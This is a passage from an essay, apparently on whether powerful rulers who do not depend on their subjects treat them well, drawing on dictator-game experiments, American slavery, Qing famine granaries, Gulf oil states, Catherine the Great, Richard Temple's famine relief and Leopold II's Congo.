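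In the second study, 168 leaders made decisions over 15 rounds, earning an average of $59 and as much as $98. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and the researchers told everyone that only about 3 percent had endorsed the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the fourth option.

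Most leaders broke the standard they had endorsed. Among those who had rejected the selfish option in advance, 47 percent of leaders with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 percent of those who gained power. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage stayed around 14 percent for leaders with little power, but rose from 20 to 25 and then 39 percent for those who gained power. Most of this increase came when they gained the more profitable option rather than when they gained extra followers.

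Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but power affected them as much as it affected the others. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, though this is one result from a fairly small sample. If honesty protects people so poorly over 15 rounds, a ruler's good record before he gains power may be weak evidence of how he will use it.

### How rulers differ from students

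The stakes in these games are tiny, and it is hard to know how larger ones would change the results. Even experiments that compare imaginary money with real stakes of $5 or $10 have had mixed results, and the step from $10 to a world economy is far bigger. But the share of his wealth that a ruler gives up may matter more than the amount, and for a very rich ruler that share could be far smaller than the half that a player gives up by splitting $10 equally.

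The closest comparison is probably the basic version of the wiggle-room experiment, in which a dictator can give up $1 so that the recipient gains $4. About three-quarters of dictators did this, even when Larson and Capra's double-blind procedure kept their choices secret. This is some of the best laboratory evidence that ordinary people will help those who have no power over them when they give up little and the effects are obvious. The recipients were students with only a few dollars at stake, and a ruler might feel more for people who were starving.

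Other differences between the experiments and real rule make the results look too hopeful. The players are usually equals who got their roles by chance, so half is an obvious fair share. Buchanan notes that people offer less when they have earned the right to be dictator, and most rulers probably believe that they earned their position. Andreoni and Bernheim also cite evidence that dictators care little about what a recipient may conclude if he is far enough removed from them, and a ruler may never meet most of the people who depend on him.

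An experimenter is also present in most of these games. List suspects that when an authority figure hands people money and then asks whether they would like to share it, the question prompts them to give. An all-powerful ruler would not get such a prompt, because nobody has authority over him.

The games are also short. Dana, Cain and Dawes suggest that people try to look fair even to strangers who cannot punish them because the habit is useful almost everywhere else, and they cannot switch it off for one game. The habit might weaken over the years in a ruler who needed nobody. In Bendahan and colleagues' second study, leaders whose power stayed the same did not become more selfish over the rounds, so repetition alone may not weaken the habit. But 15 rounds are a poor guide to a 40-year reign, or to the much longer one that AI-driven medicine might allow.

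## Subjects as judges: slaves, famine victims and citizens of oil states

Players in dictator games hold power for about an hour, while masters and monarchs have held it over dependent people for lifetimes. This longer record is hard to interpret because most rulers who treated their dependents well also needed their labor or feared that they would revolt.

The most informative cases are those where a ruler hardly needed the people he ruled, or where historians can separate his need for them from his wish for their esteem. Settlers mostly wanted Native Americans' land rather than their labor, and treated them terribly, but few settlers cared what Native Americans thought of them. Slaveholders, Chinese emperors and oil monarchs, by contrast, often claimed to want their dependents' gratitude.

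### Masters who saw themselves as fathers

American slaveholders liked to describe themselves as fathers to the people they owned, and the historian Eugene Genovese argued in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974) that many of them meant it. Between 1831 and 1861, as the movement against slavery grew, a group of slaveholders tried to make slavery more humane and so more secure politically. They condemned cruelty, spoke of their "family, black and white", and called feeding and clothing their slaves a duty and a burden. Genovese thought they "desperately needed the gratitude of their slaves" to see themselves as moral people.

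If a master claimed to be a good father, his slaves could hold him to what a good father owed his family. In Genovese's account, favors such as a garden plot or a free Sunday gradually became customary rights, which a master could not easily take back.

Masters also needed slaves to work, so these customs do not prove that masters gave up anything for gratitude. Slaves could slow down, feign illness, break tools or hide in the woods for a few days, so even a master who cared nothing for their opinion had a reason to keep the customs they had come to expect.

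Another historian of slavery, Walter Johnson, doubts that masters governed as fathers at all. In *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (2001), he writes that most of the evidence for their fatherly feelings comes from three kinds of statement. Masters grieved for slaves who had just died, usually in letters to other slaveholders. They complained of betrayal when their slaves left at the end of the Civil War. And they boasted of ruling without the whip. One who did so in an 1838 letter explained that he told his slaves he would sell them if they misbehaved. This was hardly gentler, since a sale could separate someone from their family for good. Johnson calls the slaveholders liars and thinks their fatherly language was often a pose they put on for one another.

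Some slaveholders may have been sincere, since a man who was only posing would have had little reason to feel betrayed when his slaves left. But sincerity did not necessarily help the slaves. Doddington, in *Self-interest, Slavery, and the Exploitation of Elderly Slaves in the American South* (2024), mentions Charles Manigault, a South Carolina planter who recalled after emancipation that kind personal feelings had generally prevailed between masters and slaves. Infant mortality among the slaves on his rice plantation had been 90 percent. If Manigault believed what he wrote, he thought he already had his slaves' affection, so his desire for it gave him no reason to change anything.

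Xenophon's Hiero worried that his subjects' love was fake. Slaveholders had at least as much reason to worry, since they could whip or sell any slave who offended them, yet many were astonished to learn in 1865 what their slaves really thought.

### What the neighbors could hear

Masters in towns had other people to impress. Frederick Douglass, who had lived both on a Maryland plantation and in Baltimore before escaping from slavery in 1838, wrote in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that a city slave was almost free compared with a plantation slave, and much better fed and clothed. He attributed much of the difference to shame. Neighbors who owned no slaves could hear a beating, and few masters would risk "the odium attaching to the reputation of being a cruel master". They especially disliked being known for underfeeding their slaves, and Douglass believed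 most gave them enough to eat.

These neighbors were well placed to protect slaves because they lived close enough to notice cruelty, they disapproved of it, and the master had to go on living among them. The slaves benefited because the master cared what his neighbors thought of him, even though the slaves' own opinion hardly mattered.

City life may have helped slaves in other ways. Owners in Baltimore often hired their slaves out and let them move around unsupervised, and a slave in a busy port had a better chance of escaping, so his master had reason to keep him content. But Douglass had lived both in Baltimore and on a plantation and had no wish to flatter slaveholders, so his emphasis on shame deserves some weight. In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), he added that public opinion restrained masters wherever it could reach them, but that it seldom reached the secluded plantation where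 he had spent part of his childhood.

Even in Baltimore, concern for reputation did not restrain every slaveholder. The Hamiltons, Douglass's neighbors across the street, owned a young woman named Henrietta and a girl named Mary. Mrs. Hamilton whipped them constantly and fed them so little that Mary fought with pigs over scraps in the street. Anyone there could have seen this, but Mrs. Hamilton either did not care what people thought or enjoyed her power more than she valued their good opinion.

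### Slaves too old to work

Slaves who could no longer work offer a better test of masters' motives, because their owners no longer needed their cooperation. If masters valued gratitude for its own sake, we would expect them to have looked after these people too. Defenders of slavery claimed that masters did. An 1841 print by Edward Williams Clay shows a white-haired couple thanking their master for his care, while he promises to spend his last dollar on their comfort.

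Doddington found many owners who behaved differently. On large plantations, old people could still cook, sew and mind children, so younger slaves could work in the fields. But about three-quarters of American slaves lived on holdings with fewer than 50 slaves, where an owner might have no such work to give old people. Some of these owners sold them for whatever price they could get, freed them with nothing to live on or abandoned them. When Marcus Tuttle moved away from South Carolina to make his fortune, he left a blind, seventy-year-old man named Burrell on a public road. A local man, John Hood, took Burrell in and asked the state legislature in 1859 to cover the cost, which it did.

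Owners stated their reasons openly, in petitions that judges and neighbors could read. In Georgia, Susan Dillard asked a court to let her sell a 68-year-old man named Bob for $100, because he would be worth less every year. In Virginia in 1862, three men dividing an estate proposed a sale at which each could buy the slaves he wanted and "those not wanted can be got rid of". The petitioners apparently did not expect anyone to think less of them for these reasons.

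They were probably right. William Craft, who escaped from slavery in Georgia, recalled that his master sold Craft's aged parents at separate times to different people and still had a reputation as a very humane and Christian man. Many slaveholders cared intensely about their honor, but this did little to protect old slaves when the white men who judged that honor did not think abandoning them was dishonorable.

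Legislators did pass laws against abandoning old slaves. Where owners could free slaves, they usually had to post a bond guaranteeing that the person was not too old or ill to earn a living. The age at which states considered a slave old ranged from 35 to 55. Louisiana's slave code of 1724 required masters to feed slaves who could not work because of age or illness. If a master abandoned them, the nearest hospital was to take them in and charge him for their keep.

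Lawmakers adopted such rules largely to protect taxpayers in white communities from having to support old people whom slaveholders had turned loose. Old slaves could rarely enforce the rules, and owners could evade the restrictions by letting old people wander off without formally freeing them. Tennessee required free Black people to leave the state. In 1848 a free woman named Jane Dougherty asked a court there for permission to stay because nobody else would look after her enslaved mother. The mother's legal owners had scattered and would not help.

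Doddington does not estimate how common abandonment was. He relies on court cases, former slaves' memories and abolitionist writing, which are more likely to record bad treatment than good. Old people were only a small share of the slaves whom owners sold, though this was partly because few buyers wanted them. Many owners surely kept old slaves from affection, duty, or worry about how the slaves' children and grandchildren would react. But his evidence still shows that respectable owners could abandon old slaves without much embarrassment, so masters' picture of themselves as fathers did not reliably protect them.

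Douglass's grandmother, Betsy Bailey, is probably the most famous case. She had rocked her master in his cradle, served him all his life and wiped his brow as he died. Douglass wrote in the *Narrative* that when she became too old to be useful, her new owners built her a hut in the woods and left her there alone to support herself.

Douglass later learned that he had been partly wrong to blame his former master, Thomas Auld, for abandoning his grandmother. When he visited Auld in 1877 and apologized, Auld replied that he had never owned her, but had brought her to his home and cared for her as long as she lived. Douglass explained in a later autobiography, *Life and Times of Frederick Douglass*, that the *Narrative* had drawn Auld's attention to her condition and that Auld had then rescued her.

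Auld may have acted out of kindness once he knew, or because a widely read book had accused him of cruelty. In either case, an old woman who was no longer useful to her owners got help because her grandson could tell thousands of strangers about her. Her own opinion of her owners had not been enough to stop them from abandoning her in the woods, and few other abandoned slaves had a relative who was a famous writer.

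### How the Qing state fed people

An emperor of China never met most of his subjects, and a starving family could do little for him. Yet the Qing dynasty, founded by Manchu conquerors in the seventeenth century, stored grain for ordinary people on an enormous scale. *Nourish the People* (Will and Wong 1991) reconstructs how its granaries worked between 1650 and 1850.

County magistrates ran ever-normal granaries. They bought grain in autumn, when the harvest made it cheap. In spring, when families ran short, they sold it below the market price, lent it or gave it away. The extra grain also lowered market prices for people who never visited a granary. In the countryside, local people ran community granaries, which collected donations from rich landowners and lent grain to farmers at 10 percent interest. Charity granaries also relied on donations, and the early Qing emperors intended them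 mainly for market towns.

In 1738 a governor-general named Nasutu proposed rules for who should get the grain. In good years only the registered poor would receive any, up to about a week's food for a family of four. In ordinary years townspeople could buy it at reduced prices, and after a bad harvest officials would open distribution centers in different parts of each county.

By the mid-eighteenth century the granaries held about 30 million shi (a shi was roughly 100 liters). Officials in Shandong province gave a hungry adult 0.3 shi a month. At that rate, the reserves could have fed about eight million adults for a year. In 1765 the ever-normal granaries of Hunan province alone released about 950,000 shi, enough to feed between 1.6 and 2.1 million people for two months, depending on how many were children. Will and Wong estimate that in years of large distributions, a province's granaries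 could feed 2 to 10 percent of its population for two months. Even if corruption and false reports halved these amounts, the granaries still provided a great deal of food.

The system cost roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of the state's yearly revenue, by their deliberately cautious estimate. They think that probably no other state in the early modern world spent so much on this every year for well over a century.

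### Duty, legitimacy and fear of unrest

Emperors grew up with the idea that a good ruler nourishes his people. In the fourth century BC, the philosopher Mencius told a king that a ruler who lets people starve and blames the harvest is like a man who stabs someone and blames the weapon. The Kangxi emperor, who laid the foundations of the granary system, studied such texts at length. Will and Wong add that the Manchus, as conquerors, had a special reason to display the benevolence that Chinese people expected of a legitimate ruler.

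Ancient Chinese writers were equally frank about self-interest. The *Book of Rites* warned that a government with less than three years' grain in reserve would not survive, and another text told princes that people in hardship would not obey them. Will and Wong call grain storage a matter of political self-interest, "not a selfless act of charity". They also take the emperors' sense of duty seriously and do not calculate how much each motive contributed.

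The Ming emperors, who ruled China before the Qing, had inherited the same ideals and faced the same danger of famine, but they left most granaries to local people. Qiu Jun, an influential Ming official who cared about popular welfare, argued that merchants moved grain better than the state did. Rulers who sincerely wished to be benevolent could therefore give very different amounts of help. The Qing rulers may have done more partly because, as conquerors, they needed to prove themselves, but their administration was also stronger than that of the late Ming.

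In ancient Rome, emperors gave free grain to perhaps half a million people in the capital, while other cities usually had to rely on local donors. This fits a fear of unrest, because a hungry crowd in Rome was much more dangerous to an emperor than one in a distant province. The Qing state sent food far into the countryside, which suggests that its rulers wanted more than a quiet capital, but they had reason to fear peasants too. In 1644, rebels from the famine-stricken northwest had captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor had hanged himself.

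Qing peasants also grew the empire's food and paid much of its tax, so the emperors needed them. Together, duty, the search for legitimacy, fear and the need for taxpayers led the emperors to spend at most a few percent of revenue on the granaries. They might have been willing to spend more, but nothing in this history shows that they would have spent even that much on people who could neither pay taxes nor rebel.

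Emperors also depended on officials to carry out their good intentions in the villages. They judged officials partly on how they handled food shortages, which gave an ambitious magistrate a reason to feed people but also to exaggerate. When the Yongzheng emperor investigated the granaries in the 1720s, he found that many were half-empty and some did not exist. In 1781 investigators discovered that officials in Gansu province had falsely reported contributions of grain. These officials were practicing cosmetic satisfaction on the emperor because his opinion could make or ruin their careers, even though hungry people knew when a granary was empty.

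### Why the granaries declined

Large granaries were hard to run. Grain rotted if officials kept it too long, but if they sold it cheaply in spring, they often could not afford to replace it in autumn. In 1748 the Qianlong emperor worried about rising grain prices, and many officials told him that the state's purchases were to blame. Reserves still kept growing for several decades, partly because officials turned to donations and grain paid as tax.

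By the 1780s officials were making less effort. A court favorite named Heshen had gained great influence over the bureaucracy, and Will and Wong suggest that an official's career came to depend more on his connections than on how well he did his job. In 1799 the Jiaqing emperor restricted distributions to years of natural disaster and told officials to stop monitoring the community granaries. The White Lotus Rebellion, which ended in 1804, left Hubei province more than a million shi short. Some provinces rebuilt their reserves in the following decades, but the great rebellions of the 1850s and 1860s destroyed the system, and the state never restored it.

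Will and Wong think the granaries' decline began with officials' choices, before rebellions and foreign wars overwhelmed the state. Confucian officials tended to treat waste and corruption as moral failings of the people in charge. They could respond by tightening controls, as the Yongzheng emperor had done, or by running a smaller program with less to be ashamed of. By 1800 they preferred running a small program well to running a large one badly. The wish to govern virtuously had helped build the granaries, but it later gave officials a reason to retreat from them, since leaving people hungry causes less scandal than corruption among the officials who were supposed to feed them.

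Fear of revolt did not dependably protect people either. The danger was greatest in the 1850s, when the Taiping rebels held much of the Yangzi valley, and by then the state was using most of its remaining grain to feed soldiers. A government that fears its people can feed them to keep them quiet or feed an army to suppress them. Feeding the people is usually cheaper while they are still peaceful, which may be why the granaries were fullest when the dynasty was fairly secure.

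### Are citizens of oil states poor?

Citizens of small, rich oil monarchies may be the closest modern equivalent of people whose rulers do not need them. Oil and gas pay for the state, and foreigners do most of the work. If a government looks after people only when it needs their labor or taxes, these citizens should be badly off.

In *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) claim that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil and that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". They blame this on the lack of incentive that Drago and Laine also describe, and expect AI to have a similar effect.

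The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries. Their citizens can use free public schools and hospitals, and United Nations estimates put life expectancy in 2023 at about 79 years in Saudi Arabia and 80 in Oman. Some citizens of both countries are poor, but far fewer than half are destitute.

Venezuela fits the claim better, at least in its worst years. Its people suffered partly because their rulers ran out of oil money, which is different from rulers having plenty and refusing to share it. A national survey led by a university in Caracas found that about three-quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021, although later surveys found a smaller share. The economy had shrunk by roughly three-quarters since 2013, as oil prices fell and the government mismanaged its oil company. Poverty had declined during the oil boom of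 the 2000s, when the state was richest and needed its people's taxes least.

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, would have been a much better example. After large oil exports began in the 1990s, its average income rose to the level of some European countries, yet around 2010 about one child in ten still died before age five. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that 42 percent of primary-age children were out of school in 2012. It also found that, in the years for which it had figures, the government spent only 2 to 3 percent of its budget on health and education and around 80 percent on large building projects.

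Life expectancy is now about 64 years in Equatorial Guinea and about 82 in Qatar. Income explains part of this gap, because Qatar's average income is several times higher. But Vietnam's average income is similar to Equatorial Guinea's, and people there live about ten years longer, so Equatorial Guinea's government could evidently have done much more with the money it had.

Rulers funded by oil revenue can therefore treat their citizens very well or very badly. This counts against any simple rule that people suffer once the state stops needing their taxes.

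### Why some oil rulers are more generous

A ruler's wish for esteem is one possible explanation for the difference. Qatar has fewer than 400,000 citizens and Kuwait about 1.5 million, and marriage, tribe and business connect many of them to the ruling families. Research on status suggests that people care most about respect from those they meet. An emir meets his citizens, or at least their relatives, much more often than the ruler of a large country does, and his family has to live among them.

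But Gulf citizens also have more leverage than their small role in the economy suggests. Before oil, the ruling families of Kuwait and Qatar relied on merchants for money and on tribes for support, so they began sharing oil revenue with people who already had some claim on them. Citizens still hold many posts in the ministries and security forces. Kuwaitis also had an elected parliament for most of the time between 1963 and 2024, when the emir suspended it. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle and has relied on relatives and security forces ever since.

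Obiang seems to want esteem, but much of it from foreigners. He gave UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, $3 million for a science prize that was to be named after him, but the agency changed the name because of protests. For an African Union summit in 2011, his government built a luxury resort with villas for visiting heads of state. These projects could impress foreigners without improving rural clinics.

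National averages for the Gulf combine citizens and foreigners, whose lives differ greatly. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and about two-thirds of those in Kuwait are not citizens. Most noncitizens are foreign workers, who tend to be young and healthy when they arrive and often leave when they become ill or old, which raises average life expectancy. Citizens get secure government jobs, housing support and generous benefits. Many migrants build roads and clean houses for low pay. Employers in both countries have had great power over whether migrants could change jobs or leave the country, although Qatar loosened its rules on both under foreign pressure.

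The people who do most of the work in these countries thus get much less than the people who do little of it. Migrants' usefulness gives them little leverage, which helps explain the gap. The state needs migrant labor in general, but it can deport almost any particular worker and recruit another, so a migrant who stops working mostly harms himself.

Whom the ruler regards as his own people matters even more, because a ruler who is generous to every citizen can still decide who is a citizen. Kuwait has roughly 100,000 stateless residents, known as the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations. They often share a language and religion with citizens but do not have the same right to public jobs, schooling and benefits. Since 2024 the government has also taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage.

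If emirs share oil money to win their people's admiration, that motive has done little for migrants and the Bidoon, whose admiration the ruling families have seldom seemed to seek. Foreign opinion has sometimes helped these groups, but the emir's standing among his own citizens may depend on keeping their privileges exclusive, because citizens would no longer see a benefit as a mark of favor if everyone received it.

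### What Saudi Arabia spent in 2011

Rulers' fear is easiest to see when danger rises suddenly. In January and February 2011, mass protests drove the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt from power. Within weeks, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending over several years, roughly a quarter of the previous year's economic output. He promised 500,000 homes, higher pay for government employees and payments for the unemployed. He also promised 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, and gave money to religious authorities, who had condemned protests.

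Saudi citizens had become more likely to revolt that winter, but they had not become much poorer, and the king had no new reason to care about their good opinion. The new police jobs also suggest that he was responding to the risk of revolt, because a king who only wanted to be loved would not have needed so many extra policemen.

Fear of revolt explains the sudden increase better than it explains the benefits Saudi citizens already had. The government had provided free schooling and health care for decades, including long periods when revolt seemed unlikely. It could afford the new spending because oil prices were high. Abdullah announced the first part of it when he returned from three months of medical treatment abroad, when a king might be expected to offer gifts.

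Qatar is harder to explain by fear alone. In September 2011 its government raised the basic pay and social benefits of citizens in civilian state jobs by 60 percent, although Qatar had seen no serious protests. The emir may have been taking precautions, but he may also have wanted to avoid looking stingy next to his neighbors, since Kuwait's emir had given every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) that January. If so, the Gulf rulers were starting to set a standard of generosity for one another.

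A ruler can easily take such gifts back. In September 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the Saudi government cut the bonuses and allowances of public employees, who made up most of the Saudi citizens with jobs. Complaints spread, and activists called for protests the following April. The king restored the payments that month. His officials said the state's finances had improved, but he also had reason to worry about discontent.

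## Peers as judges: Catherine the Great, Richard Temple and Leopold II

Rulers often care more about what famous or powerful outsiders think of them than about what their subjects think. Outsiders are harder to frighten, so their praise is worth more, but a ruler may be able to win it without doing anything for the people who depend on him. Catherine II of Russia courted French philosophers, the colonial administrator Richard Temple answered to other British officials, and Leopold II of Belgium wanted all of Europe to see him as a philanthropist.

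### Catherine and the philosophers

Catherine took the Russian throne in 1762, after guards officers overthrew her husband, Peter III. He died within days in the custody of her supporters, who almost certainly killed him. She was a German princess with no hereditary claim to Russia, and she sought approval abroad. Nine days after the coup, she invited the philosopher Denis Diderot to publish his *Encyclopédie* in Russia, because the French authorities had banned it (Gorbatov, *Le voyage de Diderot en Russie*, 2007). She won over France's leading writers with flattery and spectacular generosity (Lentin, *Catherine the Great and Denis Diderot*). In 1765 she bought Diderot's library, let him keep it for life and paid him a salary as its librarian.

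She also wrote to Voltaire, the most famous writer in Europe. In a 1763 letter (in *Lettres de l'impératrice de Russie et de M. de Voltaire*), she joked that she had committed a mortal sin. She had left a heap of petitions and delayed several people's fortunes because she was so eager to read something he had written, and she did not even repent. She evidently expected this compliment to please him more than it made him wonder about the petitioners.

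In 1767 Catherine summoned a commission to draft a new code of laws and wrote an Instruction to guide it. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *Catherine the Great* reproduces articles from the Instruction in which she condemns torture as contrary to nature and reason and calls for laws that apply equally to every citizen. She writes that rulers should not reduce people to slavery unless absolutely necessary, and she criticizes lords who tax their peasants without considering how the peasants could find the money.

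Most of the Instruction was other people's work. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *I Write on Human Skin*, 294 of the 526 articles in the first part came word for word from the French philosopher Montesquieu, and more than a hundred others from the Italian penal reformer Cesare Beccaria. Catherine admitted to robbing Montesquieu and hoped he would forgive her for the good of 20 million people. The borrowing probably helped her reputation, because educated Europeans found their own ideas in an empress's laws. According to the editor's preface to Diderot's *Observations sur le Nakaz* (2012), the Instruction appeared in French in 1769 and went through thirty editions in four years. France's government banned it, which must have pleased the philosophers. The Instruction reached a far larger audience than the sham villages that her minister Potemkin supposedly built along her route,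 though Catherine is better known for the villages today.

About half of Russia's peasants were serfs, whom noble landlords could buy and sell. Milestone Documents' *Catherine II of Russia* points out that the Instruction largely avoided the question of serfdom, and that free peasants, but not serfs, had deputies on the commission. Catherine later recalled that advisers who read her draft had struck out more than half of it. The commission never produced a legal code.

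### The decree on serfs' petitions

On August 22, 1767, a few weeks after the commission first met, Catherine's Senate ordered penal labor for life at Nerchinsk in Siberia for serfs who submitted unlawful petitions against their masters, especially to the empress herself. Officials were also to flog them with the knout, a heavy whip. Their masters lost little, because the state counted each exile toward the recruits they owed the army. Priests had to read the decree aloud every Sunday for a month and then once a year, so that nobody could plead ignorance. A 1765 decree, the later of Catherine II's *Two Decrees*, had already let landlords send disobedient serfs to penal labor themselves.

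The historian Alison Smith (2025), in *To Each Their Grievance Is Bitter and Unbearable*, thinks it is too simple to treat the decree of 1767 as proof that Catherine was a hypocrite, as many histories do. Throughout the century, Russian rulers had forbidden people of every rank to hand them petitions directly, and the Senate cited these older bans instead of claiming to make new law. Catherine wrote in her memoirs that kneeling petitioners had blocked her way into church, and that senators blamed her for being too lenient. She also kept three secretaries to receive requests that officials could not settle.

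This makes Catherine look less deceitful, but it did not help the serfs. Under rules the Senate issued in 1765, a commoner who wrongly petitioned the empress faced a month of hard labor for a first offense and permanent exile only for a third. A serf who complained of his master could now be sent to Nerchinsk for a first offense. Serfs knew better than anyone how landlords behaved, so by punishing their complaints Catherine also cut herself off from the facts, much like the dictators in experiments who chose not to learn how their decisions affected others.

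### What the philosophers admired

Catherine seems to have sincerely disliked serfdom. In *Serfdom and State Power in Imperial Russia*, Bartlett (2003) explains that she wanted to change it when she came to power, but the nobles, whose help she needed to govern, opposed her. When she tried reforms on her own estates, her peasants resisted violently. From 1773 to 1775 the Cossack Emelian Pugachev led a revolt of Cossacks and peasants that threatened the whole state. After that, she made no more public gestures toward reform.

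Bartlett thinks Catherine left serfdom in place mainly because she had no pressing need to act. Most Europeans still accepted slavery, and neither her security nor her reputation required her to do anything about serfdom. Europeans held up Henry IV of France and Peter the Great as model rulers because they had won wars, made laws and governed for their subjects' good. Catherine could do all of this without freeing the serfs.

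Voltaire's letters fit this account. In an August 1774 letter, *To Catherine the Great*, he called her a "victorious and legislating empress" and joked that he had feuded with the Turks and Pugachev for her sake. Earlier that year he had told her he hoped Pugachev would soon hang. Pugachev had promised the serfs their freedom, but Voltaire thought people should be educated before they were emancipated, according to *Second Serfdom and Wage Earners in European and Russian Thought*, a chapter by the historian Alessandro Stanziani. The death of Catherine's husband, Peter, did not trouble Voltaire much either. Officially Peter had died of colic, and in a letter in his *Correspondance* Voltaire remarks that Catherine told him about all the good she was doing but never mentioned this colic.

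Diderot came closer to asking Catherine to do something for the serfs. He reached St. Petersburg in October 1773, talked with her about three times a week, and wrote 65 papers for their discussions. Gorbatov writes that when Diderot asked whether serfdom harmed agriculture, Catherine replied that she knew of no country where peasants were so attached to their land and farms. Her reply was literally true because the law forbade serfs to leave. Years later she said that his advice would have overturned every institution in her empire, and that he worked on paper while she had to work on human nature, which is more easily offended.

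On his way home, Diderot wrote a sharp critique of Catherine's Instruction in which he called her a despot. But he never published it, and Gorbatov notes that he told his friends and correspondents in France how well the visit had gone. Catherine read the critique only after his death, when she received his library, and she dismissed it as babble. Although Diderot doubted her, he had kept giving her the public admiration she wanted. He may have held back partly out of gratitude, because her money had rescued him from financial trouble.

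European opinion sometimes restrained Catherine in matters her admirers cared about. In December 1773 she complained to one of her governors that the revolt would probably end in hangings, and that Europe would think Russia had gone back to the time of Ivan the Terrible. She later told her officials to keep executions few and quick, and the Moscow court that tried the rebel leaders condemned only six men to death. But by then her army had executed hundreds of rebels along the Volga, where few foreigners were watching.

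In 1783 Catherine extended Russia's poll tax to Ukraine, which bound peasants there to their place of residence and largely finished turning them into serfs. Bartlett attributes this to her wish for revenue and uniform administration. She also gave her favorites and officials estates with hundreds of thousands of peasants, many in lands she had taken from Poland. She kept her standing abroad despite these policies.

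Artamonova takes a more favorable view of Catherine in *The Enlightenment and Social Emancipation under Catherine II*, arguing that the empress did not dare to abolish serfdom but prepared the cultural and moral ground for its abolition. Bartlett agrees that she made the peasants' condition a public issue. But two of her successors also disliked serfdom and left it largely alone while Russia was winning wars. Abolition came in 1861, 65 years after her death, and defeat in the Crimean War did more to bring it about than anyone's wish to look enlightened.

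### Richard Temple and the price of saving lives

Catherine's admirers mostly overlooked the serfs. Richard Temple's colleagues in British India paid close attention to how he treated hungry people, and many thought he treated them too well.

When crops failed in Bihar in 1873, Temple took charge of relief and soon became lieutenant-governor of Bengal, which then included Bihar. His government imported about 450,000 tons of rice from Burma and distributed it generously. The Environment & Society Portal's *Government response* reports that the famine caused few or no deaths, but that many British officials criticized Temple for spending too much. *The Economist* complained that such relief would teach Indians to think the government had a duty to keep them alive. The critics gave Temple little credit for the lives he had saved, though they had a reasonable point about planning, since the famine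 turned out milder than he had feared and about 100,000 tons of grain was left over.

A much larger famine began in southern India in 1876. According to *Famine Campaign in Southern India*, a contemporary account by the journalist William Digby, the government in Madras started buying grain, and rumors exaggerated its 30,000 tons to 300,000. The central government, which wanted to leave the grain trade to merchants, objected. On January 6, 1877, officials discussed the crisis in the viceroy's tent at Delhi, just after lavish celebrations to proclaim Queen Victoria Empress of India. Sir John Strachey, who was in charge of finance, suggested sending Temple to the south.

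Temple made it harder to qualify for relief and cut what people received. People on the relief works broke stones or dug canals. He set a man's daily wage at one pound of grain and one anna, a sixteenth of a rupee, and women and children got less. William Cornish, the sanitary commissioner of Madras, objected that nobody could do heavy labor for long on so little food. He recommended at least a pound and a half of grain, with vegetables and some protein. Within months the Madras government raised the ration to a pound and a quarter and added a little dal.

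Temple toured the famine districts quickly. In March 1877 the Allahabad Pioneer's *The Famine* described how officials in one district gathered relief workers at each railway station, where Temple walked rapidly along their lines while his train waited. The reporter thought a glance was enough to show that nearly all of them were poor laborers with nothing to fall back on. Temple could have seen from it whether they deserved relief, but hardly whether they were getting enough to eat.

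Wikipedia's *Great Famine of 1876–78* puts deaths from hunger and disease at 5.25 million in the British-ruled areas alone, while *The Kiplings and India*, a collection of writings from the period, gives a range of 6 to 10 million for the whole famine. Nobody can say how many of these people would have survived if they had received relief on the same terms as in Bihar. The drought was far more severe than Bihar's and affected about 58 million people, many of whom died without reaching a relief camp.

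Historical accounts commonly link the harsher policy to the complaints about Bihar. The Environment & Society Portal states that Temple took the criticism to heart, and Wikipedia describes him as sensitive to any new accusation of excess. The historian Mike Davis, in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), presents him as eager to live down his reputation for extravagance.

But Temple was also following orders. Lord Lytton, the new viceroy, wanted to save money and had told him that the government could not try to save every life at any cost. Another official would probably have made cuts too, though perhaps not such deep ones. Temple's motive was also partly instrumental, since his superiors controlled his career, and he became governor of Bombay during the famine. His case is therefore weak evidence about the desire for esteem for its own sake. It does show that a capable man who already knew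 how to prevent deaths could turn to a deadlier policy when the people who judged him cared more about expense.

The Qing emperors judged their officials partly on how they handled food shortages, and British standards later moved in the same direction. The deaths of 1876–78, when people were living on Temple's wage, embarrassed the government into appointing a famine commission, whose work led to written rules on when and how officials must provide relief.

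### How Leopold won the Congo

Unlike Catherine and Temple, Leopold II won power over the people he mistreated largely by promising to help them. Belgium had no colonies, and its government did not want any. In 1876 the king invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association that was supposed to bring science and civilization to central Africa and end the slave trade there. His agents, led by the explorer Henry Morton Stanley, then collected treaties from Congolese chiefs.

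Other governments accepted Leopold's claims, partly because each preferred him to its rivals and he promised free trade. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Leopold II of Belgium*, 13 European countries and the United States recognized him around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 as ruler of most of the area he claimed, which was 76 times the size of Belgium. The territory, which he called the Congo Free State, belonged to him personally and not to the Belgian state. In 1889–90 he hosted an international conference against slavery.

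In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2007) describes how the king made money in the Congo, first from ivory and then from rubber. His private army, the Force Publique, set villages quotas of wild rubber. It paid its men low wages plus commissions on what they delivered, and no law restrained them. They beat, mutilated and killed people who fell short. Soldiers had to bring back severed hands as proof of the rebels they claimed to have killed, so some cut hands from children and from people who were still alive. Estimates of the total deaths, including those from disease and hunger, range from 2 to 15 million because nobody had taken a census before Leopold took control.

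### Eighteen years of exposure

George Washington Williams, a Black American historian who had traveled up the Congo River, published an open letter to Leopold in 1890 that accused his state of fraud, enslavement and murder. Newspapers discussed it briefly, and Leopold's supporters attacked Williams's character. Williams died the next year. Missionaries continued to report atrocities.

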